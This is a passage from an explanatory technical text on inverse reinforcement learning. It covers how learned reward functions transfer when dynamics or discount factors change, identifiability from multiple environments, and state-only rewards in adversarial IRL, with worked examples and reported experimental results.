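| Job now | 1 | 1 |
| Course worth 0, then job worth 3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Course worth −4.5, then job worth 8 | 2.7 | −0.5 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the course and the later job are worth a total of 2.7 under either reward, so the person behaves the same way. A receiving system that plans with a discount factor of 0.5 will recommend the course under the first reward and the immediate job under the second.

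The second reward is the first with potential shaping added, using a potential of −5 for being on the course. Starting the course changes the reward by 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5, and finishing it changes the reward by +5. At 0.9 the later gain exactly repays the earlier loss. At 0.5 the gain of 5 counts for only 2.5, so the course loses 2 points of value that it had under the original reward. In general the value of the course changes by

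$$(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\,\Phi(\text{course}),$$

where $\gamma_1$ is the person's discount factor and $\gamma_2$ the receiving system's. If the two are close, a larger potential makes up for it. With a potential of −200, the course is worth −180 and the job after it 203. This still comes to 2.7 at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.89 it comes to 0.67, so the immediate job wins, while the original reward gives 2.67 and the course still wins.

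The receiving system's discount factor might differ on purpose. Suppose a person plans with a discount factor of 0.5, and an adviser plans on their behalf with 0.9 to keep them from neglecting their future. The person takes the course. They may be neutral about it and want the good job (rewards of 0 and 3), or they may enjoy the course and end up in a bad job (rewards of 2.5 and −2). Both pairs of rewards are worth 1.5 at the person's discount factor. At 0.9, the first pair is worth 2.7, so the adviser should encourage the course. The second is worth 0.7, less than the immediate job, so the adviser should talk them out of it. To correct for short-sightedness, the adviser has to know which rewards the person has, but the person's choices don't reveal this.

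Asking the person to compare whole plans doesn't help either. They would choose between "job now" and "course, then job" the same way under both rewards, because they apply their own discount factor. The system would need to ask about part of a plan, for instance whether they would take the course if it didn't lead to a job.

### How the format of the reward matters

In the course example, shaping did harm because the discount factor changed. If only the dynamics change, whether shaping does harm depends on the format.

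Shaping a reward that depends on the whole transition (the state, the action and the next state) is harmless in every environment with the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate show that shaping and scaling are the only changes to such a reward that preserve a person's preferences between all gambles over paths.

That is slightly more than a receiving system needs, because some of those gambles cannot occur in any environment. Skalse and Abate describe two rewards that are zero except after one action in one state. The first reward is 1 if the person then stays in that state and 0.5 if they move to a second state, and the second reward swaps these numbers. The two rewards differ by more than shaping and scaling, but in every environment the policy that takes that action more scores higher under both.

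Many systems store a simpler reward, $R(s,a)$, which depends only on the state and the action. It has no place for the next state, so shaping has to use an average over next states:

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_{\text{old}}(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The old dynamics are now part of the stored reward. When the dynamics change to $P_{\text{new}}$, the shaping no longer cancels, and each step carries an error of

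$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P_{\text{old}}(s'\mid s,a)-P_{\text{new}}(s'\mid s,a)\big)\Phi(s').$$

The shaped version of the speed reward from the stairs case, with its potential of 5 for the landing, can fail badly when the environment changes. Stored by state and action, it gives 4.5 for the action "climb" in the lobby. Suppose the stairwell door jams, so that someone who tries to climb stays in the lobby and can choose again every minute. The person should take the slow lift, which is worth 7.3. But the stored reward still gives 4.5 for every attempt to climb, so trying forever is worth 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45. A system that plans with this reward will have the person push at the jammed door indefinitely.

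Storing the reward over whole transitions would keep "climb and reach the landing" separate from "climb and stay in the lobby", and shaping adds nothing to the second. But the source system never encountered a jammed door, so the number stored for a failed climb could be 0 or 4.5 or 1,000. Two rewards over states and actions cannot differ by redistribution alone. Using that format therefore removes the slippery-floor problem in its original form, but shaping remains tied to the old dynamics. With either format, the receiving system's reward may be badly wrong after the change.

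### Does anyone learn rewards like these?

The theorems show that the data cannot rule out a reward like C, but not that a learning system would choose it. C gives a penalty of 199 for landing where one aimed and a bonus of 101 for slipping, and an engineer who found this in a model of a person's values would suspect a fault. Most learning methods tend to favor simpler or more probable rewards, and a worst case over all rewards does not take this into account.

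Skalse and Abate accept this point and show how to include it in their analysis. Suppose the person's true reward has at least a 95% chance of belonging to some set of likely rewards, such as those that are simple to describe or zero almost everywhere. Suppose also that the learner picks a reward from this set whenever one fits the data. If any two likely rewards that fit the same data roughly agree in the new environment, the learned reward has at least a 95% chance of being close to the true one.

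This works well on the slippery floor. Reward A is non-zero for two kinds of landing and B for six, so a learner that favours zeros will choose A over B. A reward of 1 for any landing on the right and −1 for any on the left is also simple, and on the firm floor it leads to the same actions as A.

A preference for simplicity works less well for the course. The reward that gives 0 for the course and 3 for the job that follows has an equally simple rival, which gives 2.7 for the course and 0 for the job. At a discount factor of 0.9, taking the course is worth 2.7 under both rewards. At 0.3, it is worth 0.9 under the first and 2.7 under the second, so a receiving system with that discount factor would recommend the immediate job under the first and the course under the second. The first reward describes a person who wants the job that follows, and the second describes a person who likes the course.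 Both kinds of people exist, so a preference for simplicity can remove strange rewards but can't determine whether someone enjoys the course.

Skalse and Abate add that any such restriction helps only if the set contains the true reward. One of their examples is the set of reward functions that each reward only one transition. No two of these differ by shaping, so the discount theorems no longer apply, but a person is unlikely to care about only one transition.

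Another option is to supply the missing information as an assumption. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study transfer when the dynamics, the discount factor and the amount of noise in the choices may all differ. They fix an "anchor", which states the average reward in each state under some reference policy. Only one of the rewards that fit the behaviour also satisfies the anchor, and the remaining problem is to estimate it statistically. Economists who model people's choices often do something similar by setting the reward of one option to zero. In the course example, an anchor that values the later job at 3 produces the first reward, and one that values it at 8 produces the second. The person's behaviour fits both, so whether the advice at the new discount factor is right depends on whether the anchor is right.

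Hao and colleagues also compare two ways of making the transfer with limited data. In the first, the source system estimates the reward and the receiving system treats that estimate as fixed. In the second, a single calculation uses the data from both environments at once. The two methods give the same answer with unlimited data. With limited data, errors in the source estimate pass directly into the plan under the first method, while the second cancels their main effect. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with this analysis. The second method needs the original observations and the data from the new environment together, so a system that receives only a finished model of someone's values has to use the first.

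### When small changes are safe

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a guarantee that looks, at first sight, like the opposite of Skalse and Abate's theorem. A reward learned in one environment, they show, does transfer to environments with sufficiently similar dynamics, up to a limited loss. If the source environment has dynamics $P_0$ and the new one has dynamics $P$, the loss from using the learned reward is at most

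$$\varepsilon_P=\frac{2}{\eta}\,\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\;D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}(P_0,P)\Big\}.$$

The first term in the brackets depends on the data through $\hat\varepsilon$, which measures how far the person's behaviour in the source environment falls short of optimal under the learned reward. $\hat\varepsilon$ shrinks as the system sees more demonstrations. The constants $\sigma$ and $\eta$ are positive and depend on the environment and on how much the person spreads out their choices.

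The second term comes from the move, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. $D$ is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the learner allows. The changes that shaping can make to a reward over states and actions form a flat space, like a plane through the origin, whose orientation depends on the dynamics. New dynamics can tilt this space, and the angle $\theta_{\max}$ measures the tilt. If the tilt is zero, every change to the reward that the old behaviour could not rule out is also harmless in the new environment. If the tilt is small, the harm is small, and halving a small tilt cuts the second term to about a quarter.

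Similar dynamics do produce small tilts. With $n$ states and $k$ actions,

$$\sin\theta_{\max}(P_0,P)\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{k}}\;\lVert P_0-P\rVert,$$

where the last factor measures the size of the change in the dynamics. The first factor is 9 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. So the guarantee weakens quickly for a person who looks far ahead.

Both theorems can hold because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards. Skalse and Abate's proof depends on adding ever larger multiples of a change that the old behaviour does not reveal, until that change outweighs the rest of the reward, and a limit on size prevents this. Suppose that no landing on the slippery floor can be worth more than 3 or less than −3, which rules out reward C. Any remaining reward that averages 1 for aiming right on the old floor averages between 0.96 and 1.02 on the slightly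 altered one, so a system with any of these rewards will still go right. The limit does not help on the firm floor, because B satisfies it.

A limit on size helps in the same way when the discount factor changes slightly, although the theorem covers only dynamics. If the course and the job after it must each be worth between −10 and 10, the most misleading reward that fits gives −6.3 for the course and 10 for the job. At a discount factor of 0.89, the two together are worth 2.6, and the course still beats the immediate job. At 0.5 they are worth −1.3, and the advice changes.

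The two theorems also measure failure differently. STARC compares the directions of rewards and ignores their scale, while the guarantee limits the loss in the reward's own units. Suppose a person's reward is A divided by 100, so that aiming right on the slippery floor is worth only 0.01. A reward of −3 for landing straight right and 1.515 for each diagonal, mirrored for the left, fits their behaviour and stays within the limit of 3. On the slightly altered floor, optimizing this reward means going left. That is the worst policy available, and the STARC distance is 1, but the person's total loss at a discount factor of 0.9 is only about 0.2. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$, a person with preferences this weak would go left almost as often as right anyway. The guarantee is therefore weakest for preferences that barely show in behaviour, which is reassuring only if the person's behaviour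 reflects how much they care.

The guarantee also requires three other assumptions. The person's choices must be noisy, giving every action some probability, as in the maximum-entropy model. Every policy must visit every state with at least some minimum frequency, and the discount factor must stay the same. If the person acts perfectly optimally instead of noisily, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour see little prospect of a similar guarantee unless the learner restricts the possible rewards in some other way.

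For a real person, the limit on rewards may be the hardest of these conditions to justify, because it has to be wide enough to include whatever they care about most. To someone with a severe allergy, a meal with nuts in it may be a thousand times worse than a missed bus. A limit that only fits missed buses excludes this person's true reward, so the guarantee does not apply to them. Widening the limit a thousandfold multiplies $D^2$ by a million, so the environments must be correspondingly more alike for the guarantee to be informative. Villin and colleagues find the same dependence in a related bound. When the source environments do not determine some part of the reward that matters in the new one, the loss includes a term that grows with the square of the limit, and no number of demonstrations can remove it.

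Their experiments show this happening with ordinary learned rewards rather than deliberately constructed ones. They generated sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, and simulated a demonstrator who had the same reward in all of them. When the ten environments revealed the same information about the reward, a system that watched the demonstrator in just one did about as well as systems that watched in several. As the environments became more different, the system that watched in only one stopped improving, no matter how many demonstrations it saw.

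Villin and colleagues then tested the systems on 1,000 environments that none of them had seen. After 100 demonstrations in one environment, the learned reward had a worst-case loss of 0.18 when the environments in the training set all differed from one another to a similar degree, and 0.24 when some differed much more than others. Behavioural cloning, which copies the policy, had losses of 0.15 and 0.20 respectively. So with one source environment, the learned reward transferred slightly worse than behavioural cloning, contrary to the classical argument.

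## Learning from behaviour in several environments

Watching someone in the old building can't show whether they have the speed reward or its shaped version, which gives 4.5 for the first flight of stairs and 5 for the second. Watching them in a second building can. Suppose the stairwell door there sticks on half of all attempts, and someone who fails to open it loses a minute and then chooses again. The lift is as slow as before and worth 7.3. Trying the stairs is worth 8.2 under the speed reward and 12.3 under the shaped version, because the shaped version gives 4.5 for every attempt, even a failed one. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$, a person with the speed reward tries the stairs 71% of the time and a person with the shaped version 99%, so a month of mornings is enough to tell them apart.

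The main remedy for reward ambiguity is to observe behaviour driven by the same values in environments with different dynamics, so that each environment rules out some rewards that another allows.

### Where two sets of rewards overlap

Let $x$ be the reward for starting the climb from the lobby and $y$ the reward for finishing it from the landing, and suppose the system already knows the lift's rewards. In the old building, the person's choices show that the stairs are worth 9, so

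$$x+0.9y=9.$$

In the new building, an attempt is worth $V=x+0.9(0.5V+0.5y)$, because half of all attempts leave the person in the lobby. Their choices show that $V$ is about 8.18, which gives

$$x+0.45y=4.5.$$

Each equation describes a line, and every point on that line is a reward that fits one building. The lines cross only at $x=0$, $y=10$, which is the speed reward.

The general case works the same way for a reward over states and actions and a demonstrator who follows the maximum-entropy model. Behaviour in one environment determines the reward up to shaping. Write $\mathcal U_1$ for the set of all changes that shaping can make under the first environment's dynamics and $\mathcal U_2$ for the second's. The rewards that fit both environments are then

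$$R+\big(\mathcal U_1\cap\mathcal U_2\big),$$

the true reward plus any change that counts as shaping in both. The overlap always contains the constants, since adding the same amount to every reward never changes behaviour. If it contains nothing else, the two environments together identify the reward up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues (2021) stated this requirement in terms of potentials: whenever shaping in one environment produces the same change as shaping in the other, at least one of the two potentials must be constant. That is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, let $P^i_a$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. The two environments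 identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1.$$

Each column shows how the reward changes when one state's potential rises by 1 in one of the environments. The rank is the number of linearly independent columns among the $2n$. Constant shifts in the reward always reduce the rank by one. If the rank is below $2n - 1$, some other change to the reward also counts as shaping in both environments, so behaviour in neither will reveal it.

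The discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ appear separately because the environments may differ only in their discount factor. In the course example, a person who plans at 0.9 shows that the course and the later job are together worth 2.7. If the same person also planned at 0.5 and showed a value of 1.5, only rewards of 0 for the course and 3 for the job would fit both values. In general, this works only if the person's actions have enough influence on which state comes next.

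Rolland and colleagues tested the condition on a grid of 100 squares where a move sometimes goes to a random neighbouring square. Two demonstrators with error rates of 0.2 and 0.4 satisfied it, and so did two demonstrators with the same error rate but different discount factors. In both cases the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant. However, the learner had the demonstrators' exact policies rather than a sample of their actions.

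### Why an unknown constant does no harm

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the return of every policy, whatever the dynamics. The ranking of policies stays the same, so a receiving system can plan in any environment with a reward that is known only up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite their own earlier proof that the reward must be identified up to a constant for exact transfer to every environment, or even to every environment in a small neighbourhood, unless the learner restricts the possible rewards.

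The argument depends on rewards continuing forever, even after the person reaches the office. The constant matters if the receiving system stops counting rewards when the person arrives. An extra 5 for each minute of the trip would make the four-minute lift worth 24.5 and the two-minute stairs worth 18.5.

### When both demonstrators look nearly optimal

A real learner has a finite number of observations, so it can only find a reward under which the demonstrators are approximately optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a very small example to show that the rank condition guarantees little in this case.

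The example world has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first source environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the demonstrator does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in the Boltzmann model).

Suppose the learner stores the exact negative of the true reward. In the first environment, the demonstrator's actions have no effect, so any reward that depends only on the state predicts the same behaviour, and the demonstrator is optimal under the negated reward. In the second, one action has a slight effect, and the demonstrator falls short of optimal under the negated reward by an amount proportional to $\beta$. The rank condition holds for every $\beta$ above zero.

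With $\beta=0.01$, the demonstrator chooses the special action in state 0 about 49.8% of the time, while a demonstrator with the opposite values would choose it about 50.2% of the time. A learner would need roughly 130,000 observations of that choice to distinguish the two with 95% confidence.

The mistake becomes costly in a new environment where state 1 is permanent and an agent in state 0 can choose to stay or go. The true reward says go. The negated reward says stay, and an agent trained on it stays about 96% of the time. The regret is about 4.81, averaged over the two equally likely starting states. An agent that starts in state 1 loses nothing, while one that starts in state 0 loses about 9.6 out of a possible 15.5. (The transition rule printed in the paper appears to contain a misprint and would give a regret of about 1.1. The published figure matches the environment described here.)

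The chance of landing in state 0 is 0.75 in one source environment and about 0.25 in the other, but the demonstrator has almost no influence over the next state in either. If the demonstrator had no influence at all, exactly the same changes to the reward would be undetectable from behaviour in both environments. So a large difference in dynamics can add almost no information if it doesn't change the consequences of choosing one action over another.

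### Measuring how different two environments are

The same problem can arise with the two lines in the stairs example. Suppose the door in the second building sticks on only 1% of attempts. The second equation becomes $x+0.891y=8.91$, and the lines still cross at $x=0$, $y=10$. But they are now almost parallel, so a small error moves the crossing point a long way. The person tries the stairs 84.6% of the time in that building. If the system estimates 85.2%, it will infer rewards of about 5.0 for the first flight and 4.5 for the second, instead of 0 and 10, and conclude that the person enjoys the first flight. When the door sticks half the time, an error of the same size gives 0.03 and 9.96.

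Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank condition with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to flat spaces of any dimension. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in $\mathcal U_1$ and a direction in $\mathcal U_2$. Each later angle is the smallest between directions at right angles to those already used. The first angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constants. The second, $\theta_2$, is zero exactly when the rank condition fails. In the two-state world, $\theta_2$ is proportional to $\beta$.

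Their theorem for two source environments says the following. If each demonstrator falls short of optimal under the learned reward by at most $\hat\varepsilon$, then the regret in *any* environment with the same states, actions and discount factor is at most

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants of the kind that appeared in their guarantee for a single source environment. That guarantee required the new environment to resemble the old one. Here the two source environments have to differ from each other, and the new one can be anything that meets the theorem's technical conditions.

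The proof uses the picture of crossing lines. Near-optimal behaviour in one environment puts the learned reward inside a narrow band around a line. The bands from two environments overlap in a diamond, which gets longer as the lines become more parallel. Its length is proportional to $1/\sin(\theta_2/2)$, and the regret grows with the square of that length. The factor $1/\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ is 2 when $\theta_2$ is 90 degrees, about 130 at 10 degrees, and about 13,000 at 1 degree.

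The other constants are worse. For the entropy model, the bound includes the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\tau}\right),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward allowed and $\tau$ is the weight on entropy. With both set to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million. It grows as the demonstrator becomes less random and so makes fewer revealing mistakes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and describe the bound as a sufficient condition for the worst case. It shows which pairs of environments are more informative, but it can't tell an engineer how many demonstrations to collect.

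Their experiment supports the claim that the angle between environments affects transfer. Two demonstrators with the same goals crossed a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind of equal strength. Stronger winds increased the angle, and the learned reward transferred better, both to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid where each action did what a different action had done before. The number of demonstrations varied from a thousand to a million.

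### Choosing where to watch

If observations are expensive, it makes sense to choose the environments that will reveal the most. Villin and colleagues give a method for this. The learner has a fixed list of environments and can ask for a demonstration in any of them. Like many IRL methods, it estimates only the weights of known features. The method then goes as follows:

1. *Warm-up.* The learner goes through the list in turn, watching the demonstrator in each environment, until its estimate of the weights is good enough to guide a choice.
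2. *Information gain.* For each environment, it calculates how strongly the best policy there would respond to a change in the weights. It compares this with what the demonstrations so far have revealed. The gain is high if the policy depends heavily on some combination of weights that the learner still knows little about.
3. *Choice.* It asks for the next demonstration in the environment with the highest gain.
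4. *Update.* It fits the weights again to all the demonstrations and returns to step 2.

In symbols, let $H_P$ be the matrix that describes how sensitive the best policy in environment $P$ is to each combination of weights, and let $H_k$ be the sum of these matrices over the $k$ rounds so far. The information gain is

$$g_k(P)=\big\lVert H_k^{-1/2}\,H_P\,H_k^{-1/2}\big\rVert,$$

taken over the combinations that at least one environment on the list can reveal. The same number limits the regret. After the warm-up, the regret in $P$ is at most $g_k(P)$ times a factor that doesn't depend on $P$. So the environment where the current reward might do most harm is also the one most worth watching next.

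After $n$ rounds, the worst regret across the list is of order $1/n$, ignoring logarithms, so doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves the bound. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. For a learner that keeps cycling through the environments, the corresponding bound gets worse as the list grows, because the learner spends most of its rounds on environments where it may have nothing left to learn.

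The ten-environment tests from the previous section also included learners that could use all ten environments. The table compares their worst losses on the unseen environments with those of the learners that observed behaviour in only one.

| How the learner picked environments | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| By information gain, no warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| By information gain, with warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
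| Each in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One environment only | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| One environment only, behavioural cloning | 0.151 | 0.200 |

When the environments were evenly different, nearly all of the improvement came from seeing several of them, and choosing them carefully added little. Careful choice helped a great deal when they were unevenly different, where taking them in turn barely beat the cloned policy. The $1/n$ theorem does not predict this advantage, because its bound beats the bound for taking turns only if the list has more environments than there are independent combinations of weights to learn, and here there were ten environments and 100 weights.

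The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a test with 100 random mazes, where the demonstrator placed different values on three goal squares. Without a warm-up, the method needed 20 demonstrations to reach the regret that taking turns reached with 100, which is the source of the paper's claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations. The version with a warm-up, the one the theorems cover, caught up after about 60. The theorems do not give a usable length for the warm-up, so Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the total and conclude that this was too cautious.

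The method often picked mazes with no route to any goal. A demonstrator in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that they have no preference among the ordinary squares. Similarly, a week when both the lift and the stairs are out of order could show whether someone minds waiting in the lobby.

Careful choice cannot make up for a list that leaves something out. For an environment $P$ that is not on the list, Villin and colleagues bound the regret, up to constants and logarithms, by

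$$\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{nm}+g_\perp(P)\,B^2.$$

Here $m$ is the number of demonstrations per round, $d_U$ counts the combinations of weights that the listed environments can reveal, and $d_\star$ also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second term is the lasting loss from the previous section. In it, $B$ is the limit on the size of the weights, and $g_\perp(P)$ measures how much the best policy in $P$ depends on combinations that no listed environment reveals. For example, if none of the buildings has an escalator, watching the person in all of them for years will not show how they feel about escalators.

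### Real people as demonstrators

The demonstrators in all of these experiments were simulated, and each had one reward function that stayed the same in every environment. A real person's reward function may change between environments. Suppose the stairwell in the second building smells, and each attempt to climb there lowers the person's reward by 1. A system that assumes a single reward function for both buildings will still find a point where its two lines cross, and will infer that starting the climb lowers the reward by 2 and finishing it adds 12.2. Those values are wrong for both buildings. A third building could expose the error, because three lines may not all meet at one point.

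The format of the reward can create the same problem even if the person's values don't change. If the system stores one number for boarding the bus, the commuter who prefers to sit will seem to have changed their mind once every bus has a free seat.

The state can be expanded to include whatever made the difference, such as the smell, the free seat, the weather or the person's mood, but this can make the reward impossible to identify. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes a variable the person's actions don't affect, no number of environments identifies the reward up to a constant. Weather is one such variable. A bonus of 10 for every rainy day adds the same amount to the return of every policy, because no policy changes how often it rains. Someone who loves rain and someone who hates it may therefore behave identically in every city where a system observes them.

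The missing information does no harm if the receiving system can't influence the weather the person gets either. It matters if that system advises the person on where to live, because the advice affects how much rain they get.

For cases like this, Rolland and colleagues give a weaker condition that covers transfer to one particular environment. The transfer is safe if and only if observing the person in that environment too would add no information about the reward. In a windy grid, where the wind was the uncontrolled variable, the reward remained unidentified however many demonstrators they added. But after four demonstrators, each facing a different pattern of wind, further ones added no information about the reward, and the learned reward produced the right policy under wind patterns that none of the four had faced. Checking the condition requires knowing the new environment's dynamics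 in advance.

A reward is easier to identify when the features it depends on are already known. Rolland and colleagues also simulated a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls for reasons outside its control. Observing two such firms was not enough to identify the reward in general. When the reward was assumed to be a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, observing the same two firms was enough to identify all three weights exactly. Accounting supplies the list of features for a firm, but nobody has a complete list of what matters to a person. If "dislikes enclosed spaces" isn't on the list, the learner will attribute the person's avoidance of lifts to some other feature. Villin and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by giving every combination of state and action its own weight, which is possible with 20 states but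 not for a person's daily life.

The method also assumes that the learner knows how random the demonstrator's choices are. If a person is half as consistent as the learner assumes, the inferred reward will be half its true size, and an agent that weighs this reward against entropy will act too randomly. The loss grows with the square of the relative error in the assumed consistency, and more demonstrations do not remove it. If the person's consistency changes between settings, the content of the inferred reward is distorted as well as its size. For example, the person with the speed reward might choose with $\beta=0.5$ in the building where the door sticks half the time, perhaps because they arrive there tired. A system that assumes $\beta=1$ throughout will then conclude that they dislike the first flight of stairs.

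The assumption that the learner can choose the environments is the hardest to meet. Villin and colleagues have in mind a robotics laboratory that can change an object's friction, or a driving simulator that can change the road. They also describe a version that picks all the environments in advance, for cases where the learner can't return to the demonstrator after each round. Both versions need someone who can put the demonstrator into the chosen environment. A system that models a person's values can rarely do that, and mostly has to wait for changes such as a broken lift or a new timetable. Rolland and colleagues suggest using such changes by observing one person whose environment varies over time while their reward stays fixed.

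This works only if the person adapts to each change. Someone who keeps taking the stairs out of habit after the lift becomes fast will look like someone who wants the exercise. Everyday changes also tend to be small or to affect every option alike, so the angle between the old and new environments is usually small. The situations that would reveal most about a person's priorities, such as a serious illness or the loss of a job, are rare, and no one should arrange them to improve an estimate.

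## Limiting the reward to states of the world

Villin and colleagues reduce reward ambiguity by placing the demonstrator in carefully chosen environments, which is rarely possible with a person. Another method needs only one environment. It limits the reward to a single number for each state, which the person earns on reaching that state, whatever action led there.

Limiting the reward to states of the world rules out the shaped version of the speed reward, which gives 5 for arriving at the office by the stairs and 10 for arriving by lift. The learner can then store only one number for the office.

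Limiting the reward to states generally helps because it leaves fewer numbers to find. Cao and colleagues count the constraints that behaviour places on a reward over states and actions, and find that there are always too few to determine it. A state-only reward has just one number per state. If the person has at least two actions to choose from, behaviour gives at least one constraint per state, which is enough to determine the reward up to a constant unless some of the constraints are redundant.

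### How adversarial IRL separates reward from shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this limit into a method known as AIRL, which does not need to know the dynamics. It trains two things together: an agent that imitates the demonstrator, and a classifier, called the discriminator, that tells the agent's steps from the demonstrator's. The discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator as

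$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's current policy and $f$ is a learned score. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment and records what it did.
2. The discriminator adjusts $f$ to classify the agent's steps and the demonstrator's steps more accurately.
3. The agent updates its policy to earn more of the reward $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f-\ln\pi(a\mid s)$.

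The person picks A, B and C about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5% of the time. If $f$ has already settled at the logarithms of these probabilities, an agent that still picks at random earns a reward of 0.75 for A, −0.25 for B and −2.25 for C, so it shifts towards A. Once its choices match the person's, every option earns zero and the discriminator can do no better than chance.

At that point $f$ only scores each action by how often the demonstrator chose it, so it is of no more use to another system than the cloned policy. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two parts:

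$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The term $g$ is the reward and depends only on the state. The other two terms, which use $h$, have the form of potential shaping and absorb the part of the score that comes from where a state leads. After training, the system keeps $g$ and discards $h$. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ matches the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states meet a condition on how they connect.

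### What the theorems promise

That condition, called decomposability, holds if chains of links connect every state to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

By Theorem 5.1, if the true reward is state-only and the learner finds a state-only reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour in one such environment, that reward will produce the right policy under *any* dynamics.

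The course example shows why the links matter. One reward gave 0 for the course and 3 for the later job, and the other gave −4.5 and 8. Both depend only on states, so limiting the reward to states does not tell them apart, and nothing links the later job to the other states. Suppose the person can also stay on the course for another term before taking the job. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 2.7 under both rewards, while leaving for the job is worth 3 under the first and 8 under the second. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$, someone with the first reward stays 43% of the time, and someone with the second, who hates the course, stays 0.5% of the time. The new option links the course to the job, so how often the person chooses it shows how they feel about the course.

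Theorem 5.1 needs a further assumption, as the commuter's case shows. Suppose the commuter can also walk, which is worth 3. The two earlier rewards for the bus (6 for sitting and 2 for standing, or 0 and 8) depend only on the state, and both fit the same behaviour while half the buses have a free seat. Any morning can lead to any of the three states, so all three are linked. But once every bus has a free seat, the first reward favours the bus and the second favours walking. The published proof requires every possible next state to have the same potential, but fitting the behaviour only requires the *average* potential to be the same for each action. These requirements are the same if each action has only one possible outcome.

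When outcomes are uncertain, the theorem's conclusion fails only if some facts about behaviour duplicate others, as they do for a commuter who faces the same two options every morning. Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where such duplication is unlikely. The version that learned a reward over states alone recovered the true reward, and an agent that planned with it under new dynamics did as well as possible. An agent that planned with a reward learned over both states and actions did only slightly better than one that acted at random.

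Conversely, a reward that produces the correct policy under all dynamics must be state-only (Theorem 5.2). The proof uses a world that amounts to two buttons and two rooms. The left button leads to a room worth 1 and the right button to a room worth −1. Rewarding the presses instead of the rooms, with 1 for left and −1 for right, produces the same behaviour. If the buttons swap destinations, the state-only reward leads the agent to press the right button and reach the good room, while the action reward still leads it to press the left button and reach the bad one. The argument works for rewards defined on states and actions, but not for rewards defined on whole transitions, which can contain shaping and still transfer to any dynamics if the discount factor stays the same.

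### The maze and the ant

The original transfer tests, from 2017, used two simulated tasks that later papers adopted as standard. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes the tasks by whether the surroundings or the agent's body changes.

In the first task, a point moved through a small maze to a goal. It had to pass a wall on the left during training and on the right during the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The rewards over states and actions encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked.

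In the second task, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. The table gives the disabled ant's average score over five runs. GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial method that scores whole paths instead of single steps.

| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
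| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −44.8 |
| Policy copied from the healthy ant | −58.8 |

The ant learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs with AIRL's state-only reward, and did not move forward at all with any alternative. Even with AIRL's reward, it scored only about 41% of what it scored with the true reward. A state-only reward does not help if the method fails to learn the task in the first place, as GAN-GCL did here.

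Other researchers had trouble repeating AIRL's success. *f-IRL* (2020) reran AIRL on the disabled ant, could not match the published score, and used the original figure for its comparison. *OPIRL* (Hoshino, Ota and colleagues, 2021) found that AIRL and other IRL methods performed worse than its own method when the environment changed.

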